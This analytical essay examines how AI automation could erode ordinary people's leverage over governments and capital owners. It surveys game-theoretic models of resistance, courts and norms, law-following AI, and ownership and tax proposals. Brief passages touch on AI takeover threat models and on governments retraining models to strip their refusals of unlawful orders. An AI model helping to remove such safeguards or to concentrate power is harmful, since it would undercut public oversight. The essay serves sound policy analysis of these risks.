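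In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, a rich democracy, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but lawmakers got inside and voted to end it within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April and said the quick vote had been possible because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police were passive in carrying out their orders. An automated force might have carried out those orders without hesitating. Rich democracies may be durable partly because their governments depend on people, and AI could end that dependence.

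### Can growth and elections absorb the strain?

Boix does not expect AI to destroy democracy in advanced countries. Extra income matters less to people the richer they are, so growth should make the wealthy more willing to pay taxes and less willing to risk a fight over democracy. Elections should also help, because politicians who ignored widespread job losses would lose to rivals who offered retraining, more generous benefits or even limits on the technology. If these policies worked, they would ease the conflict over democracy, a process Boix calls re-equilibration.

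Voters won public spending on clinics and schools in the twentieth century partly because businesses needed healthy, educated workers and so had a reason to accept it. Boix acknowledges that AI firms that employed only a fraction of the workforce might oppose such spending. The same dependence on workers weakens Goldstein and Salib's historical example. They note that Marx predicted a crisis of capitalism and that democracies built welfare states instead, but those democracies did so when employers and armies needed the people who benefited.

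Boix attaches two more conditions, that the shock not be too sudden or too large and that politicians still answer to the public. Money could undermine the second condition. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10% to 15% of all federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. Over the same period, they went from giving about as much as labor unions to four times as much.

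Boix expects poorer countries to suffer most, because they may lose factories to automated plants in rich countries and would have less money to help the workers who lose their jobs.

Boix is optimistic partly because owners tolerate democracy more readily if they can move their wealth out of a government's reach, and AI know-how moves easily. But democracy might then survive because voters can't take much from the owners. People would keep their elections but could lose the ability to make owners pay for a remedy, an ability that Goldstein and Salib expect elections to preserve.

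### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026, AI was a prominent issue in US congressional elections for the first time. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats won both houses by wide margins.

The AI industry spent heavily. Its best-known campaign group, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But industry-funded groups did poorly and groups that favored stronger safety rules did well, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the news site Transformer in November.

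This is a mildly encouraging sign that money can't always buy AI policy. But Transformer also judged that AI as an issue had swayed few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so candidates may have won or lost for other reasons. The safety side also had corporate money, including $20 million from Anthropic to one group that supports regulation, so the contest was partly between AI companies.

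Little can change before January 2027, because the outgoing Congress, with Republican majorities in both houses, sits until then. After that, Democrats will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas on their own authority, and WilmerHale expects AI to top their agenda. Passing laws will be harder, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

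The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause advanced AI development. In November, *Reason* magazine reported that Casar had named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress. In Transformer's view, strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

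Even a strict new law would not show that votes are enough without other leverage. The Americans who voted in November still do most of the country's work, pay most of its taxes and serve in its armed forces. A politician who listened to them might have feared losing the election, but might also have feared strikes, lost tax revenue or disloyal police, and the election results don't show which fear mattered. The campaign also centered on harms that many voters personally feel or fear. A harm that falls mainly on a few thousand rejected job applicants may never decide an election, even while everyone's work is still needed.

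## Courts, norms and the people who enforce them

A single rejected applicant can win a lawsuit, even though a few thousand of them may be too few to swing an election. If the law gave everyone a right to human review, a judge could order it even if few people wanted it and their work was worth little. But judges don't command the police or collect taxes, so the order helps only if people with power obey it. The main explanations for why powerful people obey courts differ in how much they rely on leverage.

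### A limit that enforces itself

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) explains obedience to law as a problem of coordination among citizens. A ruler can survive losing one group's support but not everyone's. The ruler therefore respects a limit if all groups agree on what would violate it and would withdraw support together, including groups the violation doesn't hurt.

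Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, use a game with numerical payoffs, played by a ruler and two groups, A and B. A group that is robbed loses 6, half of which is wasted. If the ruler robs only A, he keeps 2 of the remaining 3 and gives B the other 1 as a bribe. Resisting costs each group 1 and succeeds only if both resist.

| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
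|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler respects everyone's rights | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Ruler robs A and nobody resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Ruler robs A and only A resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Ruler robs A and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Ruler robs both and nobody resists | 12 | 2 | 2 |

If this happens only once, B gets 9 by keeping quiet and 7 by helping A, so B keeps quiet. A knows this and doesn't resist alone. The ruler robs A, getting 8 instead of 6.

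B has more to lose if the three will deal with one another for years. Suppose the groups have agreed to resist every violation together, and that if either ever fails to, the ruler will rob both from then on. By taking the bribe, B gains 2 this year but gets 2 instead of 8 in every later year. If B values income next year at a fraction d of income this year, helping A pays when

6d / (1 − d) > 2,

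which means when d is more than 1/4. Most people care about next year more than that. B would therefore help, and a ruler who expects this leaves both groups alone.

A written constitution makes this easier by publicly defining in advance what counts as a violation. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, applies similar reasoning to elections. People see a government's performance differently, so they have trouble agreeing on when to rebel, but everyone can see when it cancels a scheduled election. Structural harms seldom produce such a clear signal. In the applicants' case, no employer broke a rule. A law requiring a person to review every rejection within 30 days would provide one, because anyone could find out whether the reviews had stopped.

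Coordination is hard even with clear signals. Cason and Mui analyzed games that 522 students in the United States and Australia played for money. When players met new partners each round, rulers robbed someone about 93% of the time. When the same players stayed together, the rate was 67% to 88%, depending on how long the games lasted, and 44% to 60% if the two groups could also send each other private messages. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found much the same when each player was a team.

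Rulers also punished groups that refused the bribe. In nine of the games where robbery continued, only the bribed group had resisted in the first round, and in eight of those nine the ruler robbed that group next. Bribed groups resisted more often when the experimenters hid the groups' identities from the ruler. AI surveillance could give a real ruler that information and expose the private messages too.

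### When joint resistance stops working

In Weingast's model, the groups' power to punish the ruler is a form of leverage. A ruler whom both groups resist ends up with 0, because nobody can rule without the support of at least one group. Suppose AI replaces some of that support, so that the ruler would keep 5 even if both groups resisted. The ruler still does better by obeying the law, which yields 6. If AI improves until the ruler would keep 7, the ruler does better by robbing people whatever they do, even though the constitution is the same and the groups are just as united.

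Because the ruler would have obeyed the law until that point, a long record of lawful government is weak evidence that the government would still obey if it needed people less. In practice the change would probably be less abrupt, since rulers can't be sure how much resistance they would survive.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends the idea from rulers to law in general. In their account, ordinary people enforce law by refusing to deal with violators or by damaging their reputations. An institution such as a court coordinates them by declaring what deserves punishment, but this works only if its rules are clear, stable, public and general. Such enforcement also fails against a company that no longer needs ordinary people's business or good opinion.

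Hadfield and Weingast criticize other theories for assuming either a government that can already enforce its laws or people who already like to obey them. People who reply that courts will protect the public from the effects of AI often make the first assumption. To be convincing, they need to explain why the powerful would obey courts even if the public couldn't punish them for disobeying.

### Law among the powerful

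One such reason is that powerful people need law to deal with one another. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, describes a leader who needs supporters to win power but will be tempted not to pay them afterward. This is a commitment problem like the one between elites and soldiers. The leader can solve it by setting up a court or council where supporters learn how the leader has treated each of them and can join forces if the leader cheats. The leader accepts this limit because nobody would fight for a leader who didn't.

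This reason for law could survive the automation of most work, since it applies as long as the leader needs some human supporters. It would disappear if machines replaced those supporters too. If several hundred owners and officials shared power, they would still have disputes over contracts and debts.

Soviet history suggests that even very powerful governments struggle to govern without law. Graver (2020) writes in *Jens Meierhenrich's, The Remnants of the Rechtsstaat*, a review of a book on Nazi law, that the early Soviet leadership dismantled the old courts, found that it could not run the country for long without law, and rebuilt a legal system under the party's control. But courts can settle disputes among the powerful without protecting anyone else.

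### The dual state

Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish lawyer, could keep practicing in Nazi Berlin because he had served in the First World War. He represented left-wing activists, secretly wrote a study of the legal system he worked in, and fled in 1938. *The Dual State* (Fraenkel, 1941) described two systems of government operating side by side.

In what Fraenkel called the normative state, courts and agencies applied statutes much as they had before 1933 and continued to protect contracts, private property and competition between firms. In the prerogative state, the Gestapo and the SS acted with what he called "unlimited arbitrariness and violence." The prerogative state also decided where the boundary between the two lay, so the Gestapo could remove a whole area of life from the courts' jurisdiction and the courts had no power to reverse the decision.

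Graver writes that judges in Nazi Germany's ordinary courts worked without political instructions and sometimes ruled against the regime. Fraenkel thought the Nazis kept these courts partly because business owners needed predictable law and partly because respect for law was deeply rooted in German society.

In a country like this, an employer could sue the company that sold it faulty hiring software and expect a fair trial, while a rejected applicant who challenged the state's treatment of the unemployed might have no court to go to. The owners of AI might want reliable courts for their own contracts, but they wouldn't have to keep those courts open to everyone. Owning property didn't guarantee protection either, since the government forced Jewish owners to sell their businesses.

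Nazi Germany badly needed most Germans as workers and soldiers, so it isn't evidence of how a state treats people when it needs almost none of them. Graver also warns against applying Fraenkel's term "dual state" too widely. Any modern society has to settle everyday disputes by predictable rules, so a loose definition would cover nearly every dictatorship and hide large differences between them.

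The law professor Aziz Huq has applied the idea to the United States under President Trump. Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, describes an administration that has sometimes ignored court rulings it disliked, and cites Huq's view that the courts will stay open for ordinary business. According to Harvard Law School's *Once eroded rule of law can be hard to restore*, Huq does not claim that this is true of the whole federal government or all American law. The US government still depends heavily on its people's work and taxes, so if Huq is right, some people can lose the protection of the courts long before AI makes anyone's work unnecessary.

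### Duty, delay and legitimacy

Officials may also obey the law because they believe they should. Hadfield and Weingast cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, which found that people comply more readily with rules they think treat them fairly. This sense of duty doesn't depend on threats, but only people have it, so a government that replaces its officials with software loses it.

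Duty to the law can also be narrow. German jurists, including committed Nazis, thought of themselves as servants of the law and still worked alongside the Gestapo, though Graver reports that this view of themselves made it impossible to purge the legal system of its older rules.

Even a government that wants to abolish a right may find it too much trouble. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Suppose abolishing human review for job applicants would save officials less than the repeal would take in time and political favors. They would leave the right alone, even if the applicants could do them no harm.

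This protects only people who already have the right. Applicants who still need a new law face the same delays and costs. AI could also speed up some changes. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated administrations to put new regulations into effect almost instantly. If that speed cut the cost of repeal from 12 to 4, officials would go ahead with the repeal.

Rulers also want people to see them as legitimate, largely because willing subjects are easier to govern. Automated policing would weaken that motive. Some rulers also care about their standing abroad or their place in history, which doesn't depend on needing their own people. But a ruler can often look lawful without protecting anyone. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and assembly, yet the government executed hundreds of thousands of people over the next two years.

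### How norms last and how they break

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave. People may follow it even where no law requires it, because they would be ashamed to break it, fear their colleagues' disapproval, or see everyone else following it.

Until 2002, diplomatic immunity allowed UN diplomats in New York to ignore parking tickets. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from countries with little corruption rarely did so. Those from Norway and Sweden left no tickets unpaid over about five years, while those from Kuwait averaged roughly 250 each per year. The Scandinavians kept to their norm abroad even without a penalty, although obeying parking rules is a small sacrifice. Penalties mattered far more for everyone else. Unpaid tickets fell by almost 98% when the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic license plates.

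Norms that rest on other people's disapproval can disappear much faster. Shortly before the 2016 US election, Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin offered people in strongly Republican states a chance to direct a donation to an anti-immigration group. People were less willing to do so if others might find out. This reluctance largely vanished when the researchers first told them that Trump was almost certain to win their state.

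Damon Centola and colleagues tested how many people it takes to overturn a convention. In their 2018 experiment, online groups of 20 to 30 people settled on a name for a face in a photograph, and then members working for the researchers insisted on a different name. The new name usually took over once these members made up about a quarter of the group. If anything similar holds for officials, a leader would need about 100 loyal appointees to change the habits of an office of 400 people, but only three in an office that automation had reduced to 12.

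Officials' training might make their norms sturdier than those of the ordinary people in both experiments, but it doesn't always. After the Second World War, the United States prosecuted Japanese soldiers for torturing prisoners with methods that included waterboarding. In August 2002, less than a year after the September 11 attacks, Justice Department lawyers approved waterboarding for a prisoner held by the CIA, which used it on him at least 83 times that month. Some military lawyers later objected to harsh interrogation. The CIA stopped waterboarding in 2003, but no president formally banned it until 2009.

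The prisoners in CIA custody had no votes and no access to American courts, and nobody needed their labor. A norm and a criminal law against torture both failed to protect them. The program later ended with the help of courts, journalists and elected politicians, who had influence that the prisoners lacked.

### When AI writes and applies the law

People can use judgment when they write, interpret and carry out laws. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could do this work more consistently and with less petty corruption, but they worry that laws written by AI could become too complex for people to understand without AI's help. A citizen can question a human official about a decision, but might need another AI system to check an AI system's reasoning.

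This would also make the joint resistance in Weingast's model harder. People can unite against a violation only if they recognize it as one. If the rules on benefits ran to a million pages and changed every week, claimants might never agree on whether the agency had broken them. AI could also make resistance easier by explaining the rules in plain language and telling thousands of people at once that an agency had treated them unlawfully. Whether it does depends largely on whether people can use an AI system that the agency doesn't control.

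Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that people could keep every formal power and still lose the ability to use it. Officials who routinely approve an AI system's recommendations get out of practice at making decisions themselves. In Sahoo's simulation, officials irreversibly lose this ability within 15 to 20 years, and giving people ways to contest AI decisions only delays the loss to 25 to 35 years. These numbers come from the simulation's assumptions, not from records of real governments. Sahoo proposes constitutional limits on delegation, so that people would have to deliberate over the most important decisions even when AI could make them faster. This still leaves the problem of who would enforce the constitution against a government that found those limits inconvenient.

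### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Some of the enforcement could also be built into the machines. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose designing AI agents to refuse actions that would break the law, even when the person giving orders insists. The scholars are especially concerned about governments using AI agents that obey government leaders but not the law.

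If it worked, this would replace some of the protection that comes from soldiers and officials who refuse orders. A president who ordered such agents to seize ballot boxes would have to find people to do it instead.

For the idea to work, developers would have to train models to refuse, and someone independent would have to test whether the models did. Legislatures would have to require government agencies to use only such models, and the agencies would have to accept them. The agencies' acceptance is doubtful in the United States after a federal appeals court accepted that Anthropic's influence over its own models could count as a security risk. Someone would have to update the models as laws changed and prevent the government from retraining them to obey, since a leader who controlled a model's underlying code and data could remove the refusals.

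The model would also need a source of legal advice. In 2002 the Justice Department's lawyers said waterboarding was legal, so an AI agent that accepted their opinion would have carried it out. An agent that followed only court rulings would have had none to follow, because the program was secret. If the agent relied on its own reading of the law, its developer would gain a great deal of influence over what governments could do.

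Even perfect law-following AI would do little about structural harms, most of which are legal. An agency's system could follow every statute and still cut off applicants' benefits. Law-following AI would be more useful for protecting a remedy that people had already won. If the law required human review of job rejections, for example, employers would find it hard to evade the requirement when their hiring systems refused to reject anyone without that review. The best time to require such systems is while legislatures can still make companies and agencies accept them.

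### Subpoenas in Washington

In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

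The FTC did this without any new law on AI, under its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. So a government can still force some of the most powerful AI companies to answer questions, and the companies take the threat seriously.

But a subpoena only produces information and doesn't determine what people do with it. The FTC's power is also better suited to cases where a company has misled or injured its customers than to harms with no culprit. An employer that honestly describes its hiring software and uses it as intended, for example, may have deceived nobody. And the FTC depends on a government that could later decide it needs the companies more than it needs the voters the FTC protects.

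### A ban and a delay in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, was due to impose requirements on many "high-risk" AI systems from August 2, 2026. The category includes software that screens job applicants and systems that decide who gets public benefits. One requirement is that people be able to oversee these systems.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days before the deadline. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also banned AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. The European Commission announced in December that the ban had begun to apply.

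The refusal test would predict roughly this difference. Nudification apps have obvious victims and identifiable makers, and few other businesses lose anything if the apps disappear. The high-risk duties are meant to prevent harms that are harder to see, and they would cost many companies money. But the Commission had also argued that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply, so the delay doesn't prove that industry got its way.

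Europeans still vote, pay taxes and do nearly all of Europe's work. Even so, the EU has postponed by more than a year a remedy much like the one the rejected applicants need. The duties remain in the law and will apply on the new dates unless the EU changes those dates again.

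## Replacing lost leverage with ownership and taxes while there is time

If machines generate the income that workers used to earn, people could live by owning the machines or taxing them, and several detailed proposals describe how. These proposals would keep people fed, but they would let people force a remedy for AI's harms only if ordinary people controlled the money or the companies it comes from. People would have to win that control while they still had the leverage to demand it.

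### Where the wages would go

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the money companies save on wages would go to their owners, who are human. The owners would not need to know how to invest, because AI could invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, those wages might fall to little more than the cost of running the systems, since companies can quickly build more computers to run more of them. If the wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

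Davidson argues that humans as a group would stay rich, but accepts that only a small fraction of them own much capital and that economic power would become very concentrated.

Kulveit replied that it is hard to own a share of everything while technology is transforming the economy. An index fund holds small stakes in hundreds of listed companies, but in such a period much of the growth goes to companies not yet listed or founded. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay Kulveit pointed to, compares people living off AI to the landowning aristocrats of the early Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Many of the industrialists who overtook them started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in.

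Suppose the economy grows tenfold in each generation and newcomers end up owning half of it each time. After three generations the original owners have an eighth of an economy 1,000 times as large, so they are 125 times richer but no longer in charge.

One weakness of the comparison is that the newcomers who overtook the aristocrats were people. The essay assumes that AI systems will come to own capital, which they can't do today. If they never do, the newcomers will be human founders and investors, and the result will be the concentration that Davidson expects. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that the law barred most Americans and Canadians from investing in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, however good their AI advisers were. Anthropic has since gone public, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press.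 Ordinary investors can now buy its shares, but they missed most of its growth so far.

Kulveit also argued that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. When Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, Kulveit answered that people who lose their savings can now live on their wages, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This seems right, and it means an economy without wages would make everyone as vulnerable as that pensioner.

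### How few people own the capital

The poorer half of American households held 1.1% of corporate shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), based on Federal Reserve data. If all income came from these assets and nobody redistributed it, those households would live on about one dollar in every 90. Liverance (2026), in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*, reports that the richest 10% own 88% of stocks. The 88% figure excludes retirement accounts, through which many middle-income families own shares.

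Total wealth is less concentrated than stock ownership because many families own a home. Even so, the richest 1% of U.S. households hold 32.5% of household wealth, the largest share since these records began in 1989, and the poorer half hold 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise in the top 1%'s share mainly to the stock market. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68%.

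The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite US estimates of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They expect the distribution of income to follow the distribution of capital once AI can do all essential work.

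AI advisers could then make the wealth gap permanent. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that if everyone has equally good advisers, everyone will earn the same return. If all investments grow a hundredfold, someone with $1,000 will have $100,000 and someone with $1 million will have $100 million. The poorer person can't catch up by working harder or starting a business, because AI does that work too.

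### Why a dividend is not leverage

People with a dividend can buy things, but receiving money doesn't let them put pressure on anyone. If the government can stop the payments, accepting them makes people less powerful, because they come to depend on a government that doesn't depend on them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the example of Saudi Arabia, where many relatives of princes hold comfortable make-work jobs funded by oil money and can expect to lose them if they cause trouble for the crown prince.

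A dividend that nobody can revoke is more useful. Applicants shut out of work by automated hiring could live on it while they protested, and could pool some of it to hire lawyers or support a candidate. In the refusal test, this makes people more likely to act, but it increases the damage they can do only if they use the money to pay for something that hurts employers, such as a lawsuit the employers might lose.

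Shareholders with votes can threaten managers directly. Suppose an employer's managers value their jobs at 30, and refusing human review makes shareholders 40 percentage points more likely to dismiss them. The managers then expect to lose 12 by refusing, which is more than the remedy's cost of 10, so they agree to the review.

Widely shared ownership can also help correct harms that no company can repair alone. Shareholders who own part of every employer can demand human review from all of them at once, so no employer falls behind its competitors by adopting it.

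### Comparing the proposals

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals by how much control they give people over capital. Basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, gives the least. A public wealth fund, in which the government owns shares on the public's behalf, gives more, and shares that citizens own themselves give more still. The table adds a token tax, a tax on the use of AI models.

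| | What people get | Who can stop it | Say over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash | Government | Only through elections |
| Public wealth fund | Cash or public services | Government | Through officials who vote the shares |
| Citizens' voting shares | Dividends | Government, by confiscating shares; company, by cutting dividends | Votes at shareholder meetings |
| Token tax | Whatever the government funds with it | Government | Only through elections |

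Growiec and colleagues show that taxing nearly all income from capital and sharing the proceeds equally as a basic income would, in theory, produce the same incomes as dividing the capital itself equally. But a few people would still own the machines, and they would have reason to hide their income, move their capital abroad and lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than the economy. Such lobbying could greatly reduce the payment's relative value without cutting the payment itself. If a basic income starts at 20% of average income and stays fixed while the economy doubles four times, it ends at 1.25% of average income.

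Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to assume that such payments would end. Rich countries already support many people whose work the market values little, especially the elderly. Wealthy taxpayers help enforce this support, because their taxes fund the legal system that catches those who cheat. But they also point out that the same reasoning could justify relying on the rich to give generously to everyone else, which nobody proposes.

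A public wealth fund can collect dividends from a company wherever it moves, and can use its shareholder votes to change what the company does. But officials cast those votes, so if a government no longer answered to its people, the fund would give it a second way to control the economy without benefiting the public.

Alaska, which has no state income tax, has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto because the payment needs the legislature's approval each year. The dividend was cut even though Alaskans could still vote and valued it highly.

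Shares held in citizens' own names would be harder to take, though people might sell them. In 1992, Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that shares meant to reduce inequality must not be transferable. But shareholders who can't sell lose the usual way to punish bad managers, so their votes matter even more.

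Those votes can be weak. Suppose an AI company's founders own 10% of its shares, with ten votes per share, while citizens own 60% and other investors 30%, with one vote per share. The founders have 100 of every 190 votes and win every vote. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* adds that managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and that people who own a little of everything have little reason to study any one firm. This would get worse if AI companies developed faster than any human could follow.

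Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme form of control in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment and has a switch that can shut it down. People could then turn off machines together, much as workers withhold their labor in a strike. This is the only proposal in the group that directly restores the power to stop production. Trammell and Ho admit that it may sound cartoonish and that mechanisms for destroying critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. The switches would also be useful only if nobody else could override them.

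### What a token tax would replace

AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. *Position* proposes adding a percentage tax to that bill. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, even if the model ran elsewhere. This would help countries that have no large AI companies and are losing tax revenue from wages.

Companies might underreport their tokens, so *Position* suggests that cloud providers check the count. If they could not verify it, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway has done with oil companies. As a last resort, the company would have to show auditors how its model generated the text. Researchers have not yet solved the technical problems with the first two methods, so for now only the last would work. Companies could also escape the tax by running freely available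 models on their own computers. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services.

Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to become nearly irrelevant in the long run. In their model, AI software becomes so plentiful that almost all income goes to owners of scarce physical capital such as computers and robots. But they treat a token tax as a tax on software alone. *Position* proposes taxing a bill that also covers the cost of the computers, so the revenue might hold up better than the model implies.

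The token tax would do little to discourage automated hiring, because it would apply only to AI that consumers buy, not AI that businesses use to make other things. It would not restore taxpayers' old leverage either. *Position* urges governments to pass the tax before they come to resemble rentier states, but the tax would itself make them rely more on AI revenue. To protect people, the law would also have to give them a claim to the revenue that later governments could not easily revoke.

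### Duvenaud's doubts about basic income

Duvenaud worries about what a basic income would do to politics. When people earn their own living, one person's success usually doesn't leave others worse off. If everyone lived on payments from a fixed budget, people could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more. Many would become full-time activists, and each group would have reason to argue that other ways of life deserved less. Governments would find so much activism hard to tolerate and might restrict protest, especially since they would no longer need people to move around freely and go to work.

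The government would also have to decide who qualifies. If every child received a full payment and nobody worked, large families would cost everyone else money, and the government might limit how many children people have. Duvenaud expects harder disputes if AI systems or digital copies of people also claimed a share.

An equal payment to everyone would avoid some of this, because no group could get more unless the rule changed for all. Duvenaud concedes that people could also campaign together for a larger payment for everyone. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, saw a tension in claiming that people would lose political power while having more time and better tools for making trouble. Duvenaud replied that this is why governments would crack down. In the refusal test, full-time activists would make protest more likely, but repression could keep it from doing much damage.

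### A deadline for forcing a remedy

The refusal test can show why the timing of these policies matters. Suppose the expected cost of refusing a demand starts at 40 and falls by 5 a year as AI replaces people. After t years it is 40 − 5t, and people can force a remedy that costs 10 only while

40 − 5t > 10,

which means before year 6. If most people recognize a harm in year 8, they are too late. Recognizing it in year 4 might not be enough either, if they then need two years to organize and pass a law.

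| Year | Cost of refusing if it falls by 5 a year | Cost of refusing if it falls by 2.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 6 | 10 | 25 |
| 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 |

If leverage falls half as fast, people have until year 12 and can still correct the harm they recognize in year 8.

Anger over the harm could push the deadline back, but perhaps not by much. The first column would result from a 50% chance of collective action and possible damage to the powerholder that starts at 80 and falls by 10 a year. In year 6 the possible damage is 20. If anger over job losses has raised the chance of action to 90%, the powerholder can expect to lose 18 by refusing the remedy, so it concedes. A year later the possible damage is only 10, and the powerholder would refuse even if action were certain.

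### Act now or wait?

Davidson would leave most work on gradual disempowerment until later. A coup or an AI takeover may be impossible to stop by the time it is visible, so preventing those is urgent. People can study a gradual problem as it develops, and they will have far more capable AI to help them. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a very strong reason to stop it.

In the example, Davidson's view implies that AI would help people recognize the harm in year 4 instead of year 8, or agree on a response in weeks. That could well be enough. But even with a strong reason to act, people would be losing the means to do so. Duvenaud also doubts that governments would let the public use AI that was good at organizing against them. In his account, people now have a lot of influence but coordinate poorly. AI should improve coordination while human influence declines, and nobody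 knows which will happen first.

One problem with acting early is that people don't yet know what they need. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, criticizes AI companies for proposing public wealth funds and new taxes before the public has decided what it wants. It argues that people win such bargains through conflict, as Americans won the New Deal amid strikes and the threat of more radical movements. It also notes that experts in the 1960s were wrongly certain that a "population bomb" would define their era.

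The essay suggests a middle course, in which AI companies commit now to share profits and compensate displaced workers only if unemployment rises past a set level. Such a promise should be easier to win early, because companies that see a one in four chance of having to pay 10 expect it to cost them only 2.5. In the example, people could force the companies to make this promise until halfway through year 7. But the commitment problem returns when the payment falls due, and the companies could also dispute how many job losses AI caused.

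Whether waiting is safe depends partly on how fast people lose leverage. The essay reports economists' forecasts of only 6% unemployment in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that it could reach 10% to 20% within five years. AI has since improved quickly, but adoption by employers has not kept pace. Some forms of leverage may also last longer than others. If people could still revolt, growing inequality might even strengthen their threat for a while.

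It also depends on how early the harms become visible. Mass layoffs would be obvious. Research cited in the essay suggests voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing, so job losses can sway many people who still have jobs. Harms like the one to the rejected applicants become visible much later, and the people affected may spend years blaming themselves.

The case for acting early is weak if early laws don't last. The right to vote outlasted conscription, but high taxes on the rich did not. Alaska's dividend suggests that a payment a legislature must approve every year is easy to reduce. Voting shares in people's own names might last longer, because a government would have to confiscate them openly from everyone at once, and people find it easiest to resist such clear violations together. This protection would still depend on resistance being able to hurt the government.
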